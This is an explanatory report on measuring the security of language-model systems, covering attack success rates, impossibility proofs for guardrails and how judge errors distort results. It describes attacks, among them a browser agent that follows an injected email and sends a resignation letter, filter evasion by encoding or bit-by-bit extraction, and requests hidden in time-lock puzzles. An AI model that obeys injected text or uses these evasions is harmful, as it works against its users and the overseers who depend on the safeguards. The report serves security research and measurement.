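# Measuring the security of AI systems: what can be quantified, what cannot, and what counts as progress

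## What measuring AI security involves

In this report, AI security means the ability of a system built on a language model to keep to its rules while someone is trying to make it break them. The system may be a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that reads a person's email and acts on it. Testers measure its security by attacking it many times under stated conditions and counting how often they succeed. The result is usually a percentage, which researchers and companies use to compare models and judge whether a new defence works.

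With ordinary software, a tester can often write down the right answer in advance. The security firm NVISO gives the example of a discount function that must return 10 whenever it is given 100. A chatbot that summarises meeting notes has no single right answer, since three bullet points may be as good as two paragraphs. Testers can only check that the reply stays within bounds, and they cannot try every sentence that someone might type. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes a team that shipped a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation). The team had tested the chatbot against known attacks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation the tests had not included.

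### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next. Suppose a user asks for something the rules forbid, and the model gives 90 percent to tokens that open a refusal and 10 percent to tokens that open an answer. A single run will probably show a refusal. Twenty runs will show about two answers on average, though neither the request nor the model has changed. (The opening does not settle everything, because a model can begin to comply and then back out, but it does a lot to set the course.)

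A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, runs of the same prompt can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Much smaller differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is ranked as more probable.

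*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this kind of variation changes whether a model refuses. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Labels varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the labelling model, which did not always grade consistently. The leading companies' models also sample their replies, but they are far larger than the ones tested, so the percentages may not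 carry over to them.

### Attacks, defences and testers

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its rules forbid. If a shoe shop's chatbot is only allowed to discuss shoes and a customer persuades it to write limericks, the customer has jailbroken it. Developers worry about people using jailbreaks to get help with malware or weapons. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden requests in a domain, because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new method for each request.

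Prompt injection means planting instructions in what a model reads so that the model acts for the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the user types instructions that compete with the developer's, for instance by telling a translation app to tell a joke instead of translating. This overlaps with jailbreaking, and the customer with the limericks has arguably done both. In indirect injection, a third party hides the instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the victim is often the user.

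Indirect injection works because a model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. It can process a sentence inside an email much as it would a sentence from its owner. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as the latest form of an old computing problem that arises wherever a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

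The danger grows when the model is an agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. The surrounding software prompts the model, carries out the action it selects, and prompts it again with the result. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an attacking program planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed the instructions in it, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

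A guardrail is anything meant to stop such behaviour. It can be a rule in the system prompt, a filter on inputs or outputs, a classifier that flags suspicious text, or part of the model's training. A simple example is a requirement that the agent ask before it sends an email.

Red teaming is attacking a system, on its owner's behalf or for research, to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that much red teaming supplies an "existence proof". One working attack shows that a weakness exists, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing how common it is. Red teaming can also be used to measure how often attacks succeed, but this requires more because the testers must say which attacks their sample represents.

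A threat model specifies who attacks, what they want, what they can access and how often they may try. One threat model for an email agent might assume a stranger who can send the user a single message, cannot see how the agent responds and wants a copy of the address book. Another might assume a paying user who types to the model directly and can keep retrying for hours. The same agent could do well against the stranger and badly against the paying user, and both results would be correct.

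### Reliability, security and skill

Security differs from reliability, though people easily confuse them. Reliability concerns ordinary users, and an average describes it well. If an assistant mishandles one request in 10,000, most people will never see the failure, but an attacker will look for that request and, having found it, can send it repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. They add that improving one can worsen the other: systems that developers tune for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and hardening a system against attack may reduce its accuracy. A good record with millions of satisfied customers is therefore weak evidence of security, because those customers were not trying to break the system.

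Larsen's experiment falls between the two. The requests were harmful, unlike most ordinary requests, but nobody reworded them to get past a refusal. The figures measure how consistently the models refuse a plain request, and someone searching for the worst case would treat them as a starting point.

A model's skill at security work is different from its own security. Many tests with "security" in their names measure whether a model can find software flaws or do other security tasks. A model might do these well and still follow malicious instructions in an email. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, reports a complaint from Gary McGraw, cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), that today's benchmarks tend to measure this skill rather than how secure the systems themselves are.

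A model's general capability does not reliably predict its security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the differences did not consistently match differences in capability.

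### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that somebody judged to have succeeded. If a tester runs one attack 20 times and it works 3 times, the rate is 15 percent of attempts.

The "or" in that definition matters because the same results can produce very different rates. Suppose the tester tries each of ten goals 20 times and succeeds in 30 of the 200 attempts, which is again 15 percent of attempts. If the tester achieved every goal three times, the rate is 100 percent of goals. If all 30 successes fell on two of the goals, it is 20 percent of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks when published rates reflect a share of goals. They also found that studies often leave their definition ambiguous.

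Like the number of attempts, the choice of goals affects the figure but is not visible in it. CAISI tried to make an agent built on a 2024 model carry out five malicious tasks, and succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. That average gives sending an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as downloading and running a malicious program. Goals can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it breaks no sensible rule, but the study's scoring counts the answer as a successful attack.

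The result also depends on the attacker, which may be a program replaying old attacks, a paid expert or a crowd of volunteers, and may or may not see how the system responds. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for that 2024 model, the success rate rose several-fold, although the model had not changed.

A judge must also decide what counts as success. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple program that searches for certain words, and judges disagree. When Larsen switched judging models, the measured share of requests on which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave inconsistent replies fell from 32 to 27 percent.

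Finally, the rate applies to a system with particular settings, including its system prompt, temperature and filters. For the same Llama model, the share of requests with inconsistent labels over five runs was 5 percent at temperature 0 and 24 percent at temperature 1. A tester who reports a rate for "the model" without these settings hasn't fully described what they tested.

Together, these choices define what statisticians call the estimand, the true quantity that a test result is meant to estimate. Here it would be something like the probability that an attacker of a stated kind, allowed a stated number of tries, achieves a goal drawn at random from those the threat model covers. The observed 15 percent is only an estimate of that probability. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the point with a drug trial. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year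 rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better. This is true even if both rates are perfectly accurate, and a larger trial would not help. They argue that comparisons between attack success rates often have this flaw.

### The view under examination

Many people who work on AI security hold some version of the view that security can be measured, that it is never perfect, and that measuring it repeatedly improves it. These three claims need separate treatment because evidence for one does not always support the others.

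CAISI says its mission is "to measure and improve the security of AI systems", and it treats the sharp differences between models in its contest as information that users can act on. The bluntest dissent is BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), which denies that benchmarks can measure security.

NIST and OpenAI both support the claim that security is never perfect. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible attack, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Any hope of firm guarantees rests mainly on formal verification, which checks a system mathematically against a specification. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues thought this approach promising but costly and not yet ready for models of today's size.

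Only the third claim tells developers what to do. OpenAI argues for it, saying that a fast cycle of finding attacks, retraining the model and shipping the fix can materially reduce risk over time, but its account of the Atlas update gives no attack success rate from before or after. Chouldechova and colleagues give grounds for doubt, arguing that a falling attack success rate is evidence of a more secure system only if the earlier and later tests estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

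## Why no AI system can be certified as perfectly secure

The claim that no AI system is perfectly secure can mean that a working attack always exists, or only that nobody can prove that none exists. The second claim is weaker, because a system could in principle have no working attacks even though nobody could certify it. NIST concluded from the proof it announced in June 2026 that some prompt will get past a system's guardrails however well developers choose them. This is the stronger claim, and the proof does not establish it. Several other results come closer, under quite different assumptions. A simple argument supports the weaker claim without a theorem.

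### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a theorem from mathematical logic to prompts. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. The paper uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

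The argument starts with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy that forbids some prompts. Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest. But anyone could make a longer one by putting a remark about the weather in front of it, with an instruction to ignore the remark, and the new prompt would also be forbidden because the request is the same.

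A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev treats all guardrails, from input filters to monitoring, as checkers. For example, a statement might be that a prompt x is adversarial and violates the policy. If a checker accepts a proof of this, it has identified x as forbidden.

The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof. The proof goes like this:

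1. Pick a whole number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is more than n bits long".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shorter ones first. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt x, the program outputs x and stops.
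4. This program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes about log₂ n bits to write, while the rest of the code has a fixed length. If the rest takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 100,020 bits, far fewer than n.
5. If the search ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x just after the checker accepted a proof that no such program exists. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never stops. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker cannot confirm it for any of them.

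Real models have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once. Vassilev points out that these windows are so large that the Earth does not have the resources to test every prompt that fits, and repeats the search argument for this finite set of prompts. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, although the proof does not show attackers how to find them.

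### Where the proof falls short

Chaitin's theorem is correct, but applying it to guardrails is a mistake. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which measures how far the text can be compressed. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, which is a different question. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints the request, just as a librarian can tell that a book is in French without knowing how small a file it would make.

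The search program also relies on too strong an assumption. It works through every forbidden prompt up to some length before it moves on to longer ones, so it needs a procedure for telling which prompts of that length are forbidden. Anybody who had such a procedure could run it on each incoming prompt and block exactly the forbidden ones. The proof therefore assumes that the perfect filter Vassilev wants to rule out exists. The search could rely on a weaker assumption and use a procedure that lists the forbidden prompts in no particular order. Every forbidden prompt would eventually appear on the list, but a filter that relied on it could never safely let a harmless prompt through, because a prompt that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later. With this change, the proof no longer assumes a perfect filter, but it still doesn't show that none exists.

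In the finite version, n is limited because a program can print any prompt by containing it. Once n is slightly larger than the length of the longest prompt, the statement is false of every prompt. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, takes 32 million bits. The search program has to include the checker, and a checker with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. For a checker of that size, no n is both large enough for step 4 and small enough for step 2. Vassilev separately considers the case in which short programs output all the forbidden prompts, and counts it in favour of the theorem because the checker never confirms the statement. But the statement is false in that case, so a checker should reject it. Vassilev also notes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are adversarial prompts, but this shows little because one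 rule can cover any number of prompts.

Finally, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail that no attack evades. The theorem holds for this filter too, because the filter can't prove facts about program length any better than others can. Such a system would be useless, but to rule it out, the practical conclusion needs a premise that isn't in the theorem, namely that the system must keep answering legitimate requests.

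No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the proof so far. NIST's conclusion may still be right, but it needs other support.

### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any text, a guard that passes every permitted output and nothing else exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine, in finite time, whether an output complies with it. "No reply may contain this phone number" is decidable, and a text search can enforce it, although the model could still comply while spelling the number out in words. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that never passes a forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and get an exact guard, which cannot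 exist for an undecidable policy.

This version already includes the premise about usefulness. An owner can still have a guard that never fails, but it will block infinitely many outputs that the policy allows. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since users might never want any of those outputs.

The standard example of an undecidable policy, discussed in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), requires a filter to judge from a program's text whether the program behaves like malware. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no filter can do this correctly for every program, because no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *LLM Censorship* concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, and adds an argument that works for outputs of limited length.

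An encrypted copy of a forbidden text is just as harmful as the original in the hands of someone who can decrypt it. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others, and the model can follow instructions to encode its answers. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, and the user may have asked the model to use that code. A filter that has access only to the output, without the code, can't rule this out for any text, so it has to permit everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues extend this argument to a model that can give only two replies. A user lets one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time in separate conversations.

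The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on the filter seeing only the output. The authors acknowledge that the strict result does not cover a filter that also reads the user's prompt, where the request to use a code would appear. They reply that the request may itself be a program, and that a filter can't always predict what a program will do without running it. The model also has to apply the code without mistakes. Extracting a 2,000-character page one bit at a time takes 16,000 requests at eight bits per character, which a provider that monitors its users could well notice.

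Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument doesn't depend on undecidability. A user can ask for several functions in separate conversations, each with ordinary uses, and then combine them into ransomware. A filter that judges one reply at a time can't prevent this, since no single reply breaks the rules. The main question is how much the model has contributed. At one extreme, a user gets every letter of the alphabet from the model and arranges the letters into a forbidden text, which the user must already have known. Most real cases fall in between, and Glukhov and colleagues think the risk needs assessing case by case.

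### Behaviour that training leaves behind

A model's own training is also a guardrail, and here there is an argument that working attacks do exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the bad component's share of the model before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt can increase the bad component's share. Because the model continues the text it has received, a sentence that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one shifts weight towards the bad component, just as evidence shifts probability between two hypotheses. After enough such sentences, the model behaves almost as the bad component would.

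Wolf and colleagues prove that an attack exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how much the two components differ per sentence and ε how close to the bad component's behaviour the attacker wants to get. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it gives less protection than one might hope. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, the authors estimated β at between 5 and 20. Even at β = 5, making the bad component a million times less likely adds fewer than three sentences to this length. Generating several replies and picking the best-behaved one has a similarly small effect, since the number of replies also enters through a logarithm. A protective system prompt does better, because the length of the attack then grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

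They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. When they fed the original model text from this copy, it became disagreeable too after about three sentences, the number their fitted values implied. The copy stood in for the model's real bad component, which nobody knows how to extract.

How far this result applies to other models depends mostly on the mixture assumption. It is plausible that α is above zero, since language models assign some probability to every token. It is less clear whether every kind of forbidden behaviour forms a component so distinct that each further sentence adds weight to it. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness on a 2023 model, and help with weapons may not work the same way. The theorem also covers only the model and its input text, so a separate filter might catch the attack. Wolf and colleagues note that a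 limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. Even so, of all these results, this one comes closest to showing that attacks exist on the kind of model people use.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer who adds a separate filter will usually want it to use much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter works. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that nobody can reduce. An attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computation to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish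 the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues require their filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything. Vassilev's theorem lacks this premise. They also assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their result for outputs is stronger in one respect. For any model, there is a similar second model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the original model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

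The weakness of these theorems is that they concern models the authors constructed for the purpose. The authors admit that a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds may be contrived, but they point to cryptography, where flaws that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a reasonable warning, but it isn't evidence that any particular product has the flaw. The theorems do rule out a low-compute prompt filter that is guaranteed to work on every possible model, though they leave open defences that use the model's internal workings.

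*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers a class of defences that rewrite suspicious prompts rather than reject them. It assumes that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prompt produces only a small change in the rewritten version. If prompts are arranged along a line by increasing risk, the defence changes nothing below the permitted limit, and because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at the limit unchanged. If the risk rises steeply enough beyond that point, the defence cannot make every prompt safe. The result doesn't apply to a filter that simply refuses risky prompts, because the switch from allowing to refusing is not continuous.

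### Checking code before it runs

Agents often write and run programs, and a theorem shows that any finite set of rules for certifying programs as safe will fail to certify some safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. Anyone can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs that operation. But a program that has run for a million steps without performing it may still do so on the next step.

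Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but no finite set of checkable rules can determine whether every such program is safe. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case.

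There is a method for constructing a safe program that a given sound rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would find the certificate and become unsafe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never performs the forbidden operation. The program is not much longer than the rulebook's checking code.

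A time limit removes the logical obstacle, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the permitted number of steps and observe what it does. But it can't always reach a correct verdict sooner by reading the code. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies, so a gatekeeper that always answers early will be wrong about some program. Similarly, in the finite version of Vassilev's argument, an owner could in principle list every forbidden prompt that fits in a context window and check each incoming prompt against the list, so the logical limit doesn't apply. Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs at least, avoiding the logical limit by making the problem finite can take an impractical amount of computation.

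These obstacles rarely come up by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6 percent of those whose status could be settled were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones at the greatest program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. Random programs are a poor model of what agents write, and a worse one of what attackers write. Still, the simulations illustrate how a method can do well on nearly all programs but fail on one designed to defeat it.

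A gatekeeper can also avoid the theorem's limits by approving only programs of a simple form that it can check and refusing the rest, including many safe ones. Alternatively, the owner can block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. For example, an owner can stop an agent from sending email by blocking the operation that sends it, without predicting the agent's behaviour. As long as the block itself works, this gives a narrow guarantee about operations that someone can specify exactly. It can't guarantee that an agent will "do nothing harmful", because no one can specify that exactly.

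### What observation can confirm

The weaker claim, that nobody can certify perfect security, does not depend on any of this. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Even after a long period without a successful attack, one may still happen. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't make the password secure.

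The argument applies to claims about an unlimited future. Measurements can support more limited claims, which can turn out true or false. For example, one could predict that nobody will break into a system this year, or that a stated group of testers, with a stated number of attempts, will find no working jailbreak.

Herley also concludes that if no observation can show that a system is secure, none can show that it would have been secure without a particular safeguard. Safeguards therefore accumulate, because new attacks give people reasons to add them but no observation can prove one unnecessary. A developer who adds a filter after every incident could easily end up with many filters and no way to prove that any of them is unnecessary.

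Even a mathematical proof of security starts from assumptions about the system and about what attackers can do. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code to verify, among other things, that it kept information confidential. Four years later, Spectre appeared, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof had not dealt with timing, so the guarantee did not hold on real machines.

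The developers of seL4 could write down precisely which parts of the system may read which data. A proof that a chatbot is secure would have to start with an equally precise definition of a harmful request, and nobody has one. If the definition left something out, an attacker could get help with a weapon through a request it didn't cover, even if the proof were correct. For the systems now in use, the difficulty of defining harm is probably a more important obstacle than Gödel's theorem.

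### What the limits leave open

None of these results shows how high the attack success rate must be. Suppose one prompt in 10³⁰ gets past the guardrails of one system, and half of all prompts get past those of another. Neither system is perfectly secure, but the first is far harder to break. A proof that an attack exists applies equally to both, because it doesn't measure how rare successful prompts are.

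Vassilev takes a similar view. The proof gives no method for finding the prompts that work, so defenders can look for them first and update the guardrails. NIST describes this as a continuing effort to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, alongside plans to limit the damage when one succeeds. Vassilev told NIST that finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in traditional software has often taken the resources of a nation state. Making attacks on AI systems that difficult may be harder, because these systems take input in ordinary language and attackers can phrase the same request in endless ways.

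## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Testers can't derive a real system's attack success rate from theory, so they have to count successful attacks, which requires a rule for what counts as one. Suppose a user uses a trick for getting past refusals to ask a chatbot how to open a neighbour's locked door. The chatbot explains how to find a locksmith and says that locksmiths ask for proof of residence. A tester who counts every reply except a refusal will record a successful attack, but a tester who counts only replies that would help a burglar will record a failure. They would report different rates for the same conversations, though neither made a mistake.

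Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as the sign of safety, and that researchers increasingly question this. In many of the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a reply instead passes if nothing in it breaks the company's policies, whether or not the model refused. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests when releasing it.)

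### What a reported rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues include the rule for judging success in the threat model, which they divide into three parts. The success criteria are a rule that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 if the reply is a real violation and 0 if it isn't. The distribution of goals describes which forbidden things attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets and whether they developed the attack on the target or on a different model.

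Together with a rule for combining repeated tries, these parts define the estimand, which testers do not observe directly. Suppose a company wants to know how often paying users could get working malware from its coding assistant. The success criteria might be a security expert's verdict on the code, and the goals would be whatever malware authors want. In practice, the company has 100 requests written by its staff and a second model that labels the replies. The resulting rate is good evidence about the estimand only if the 100 requests resemble those of real malware authors and the second model mostly agrees with the expert.

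Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison between two rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence: the quantities that the rates are meant to estimate must be worth comparing. They found a well-known study that failed this requirement by comparing one jailbreak's best result from 392 replies per request with another's result from a single reply. The second requirement is measurement validity: each rate must measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

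A definition of a successful attack can be precise without being useful. If a tester defined a violation as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", a text search could measure the violation rate without error, but that rate would have nothing to do with security.

OpenAI similarly advises against directly comparing scores in older system cards with those in the Astra card, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. When it publishes comparisons itself, it lists earlier models' scores next to the new model's and notes that the earlier models' scores may differ from those it published at their launch. A chart of a company's progress that takes one score from each system card could easily show changes in the test instead.

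### Test requests that break no rule

The set of 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues. They wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of the large AI providers. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested answered between 31 and 52 percent of the requests in ways that counted as violations, and as many as 94 percent in some categories. These rates may mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were poor examples of harm.

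Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged whether answering them would violate OpenAI's policy. In the category for political activities, which the policy restricted, they found one clear violation among ten requests, with seven borderline and two clearly harmless. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks did best in this category, with success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

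A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine requests would have an attack success rate of 90 percent on this list, even though it never clearly broke the policy. If its developer then trained it to refuse all questions about politics, the rate would fall to zero. That would look like a large improvement, but the model would be no more secure against the one clear violation, which it already refused, and it would be less useful to other users.

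Even when every request is harmful, the way testers choose them can favour one system. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI instructed attacking models to jailbreak its earlier models, then gave the resulting prompts to GPT-6 Astra and to two of those earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier models refused less often, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat them. A new model would probably refuse more of these prompts than the earlier models did, even if it were no harder to jailbreak in general.

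OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's habits from the data. This was a sensible precaution, but Astra still had an advantage because the prompts targeted the older models. The result is decent evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked before, but weaker evidence of how much more secure it is than its predecessors.

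### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even when the requests are good and the success criteria are clear, the judge will make mistakes, and we can calculate their effect on the rate with simple arithmetic.

Let a be the true rate, the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of all attempts, and contribute TPR × a to the reported rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and contribute FPR × (1 − a). On average, then,

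expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how equally secure systems can appear different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. Yet the expected measured success rates are 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other.

The judge's error rates follow from these numbers. When a is 0.5, the judge's accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR is 0.6 higher than FPR. The expected rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so for the system that scores 0.46 they add up to 0.92. Only a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 fit both conditions. For the system that scores 0.60, the values are 0.90 and 0.30. With 1,000 attempts on each system, the expected counts are:

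| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 380 | 450 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Reported attack success rate (share of attempts) | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

Readers told only that "our judge is 80 percent accurate" would therefore not learn that the judge is too strict with one system and too lenient with the other.

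A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the distortion by solving the equation for a:

a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs good estimates of TPR and FPR, so people usually have to label a sample of each system's replies by hand. Errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the tester estimated the judge's FPR for system A at 0.20 instead of 0.16, the corrected rate would be 46 percent, and the correction would have achieved almost nothing.

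False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose developers improve system A until only 1 percent of attacks succeed, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The expected measured rate is then 16.6 percent, nearly all of it false positives. If the tester again used 0.20 for the FPR, the correction would give an impossible success rate of about −6 percent. Judges therefore need to become more accurate as systems become more secure, because an error rate that hardly matters when half of all attacks succeed can produce most of the measured successes when only 1 percent do.

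A judge with the same error rates for both systems causes less trouble. The expected difference between the measured rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. If TPR is 0.6 higher than FPR, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 12 points, but the systems will stay in the right order. Apart from chance, the order can be wrong only when the judge's error rates differ between the systems.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for a violation. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Some jailbreaks can also cause judging errors. They add a string of gibberish to the request, and a model confused by it may produce a worthless reply that looks to a judge like compliance, which gives the jailbreak a better score than it deserves. In another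 study, the judge counted replies that consisted only of an end-of-text marker as successful attacks until the researchers filtered them out.

Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. Some tests give an attacker a budget of attempts and count the defence as successful only if every attempt fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that with a large budget the grader has to be as robust as the model, and that results are likely to vary more. If a grader wrongly counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a perfectly secure model will appear to fail on about 40 percent of goals when the attacker gets 50 attempts at each.

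### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a free program that people use to test models. Garak sends a model a large collection of attacks and reports a success rate for each type. Most of its built-in judges (82 percent) follow fixed rules, such as searching for phrases that usually appear in refusals. If a refusal contains none of those phrases, the judge can record a successful attack.

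They ran 25 types of attack on three models (a small one from Mistral, a large one from Cohere, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's usual judges labelled each reply, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions about what counts as a successful attack. Both labelled the same replies, so any difference in the results came from the judging.

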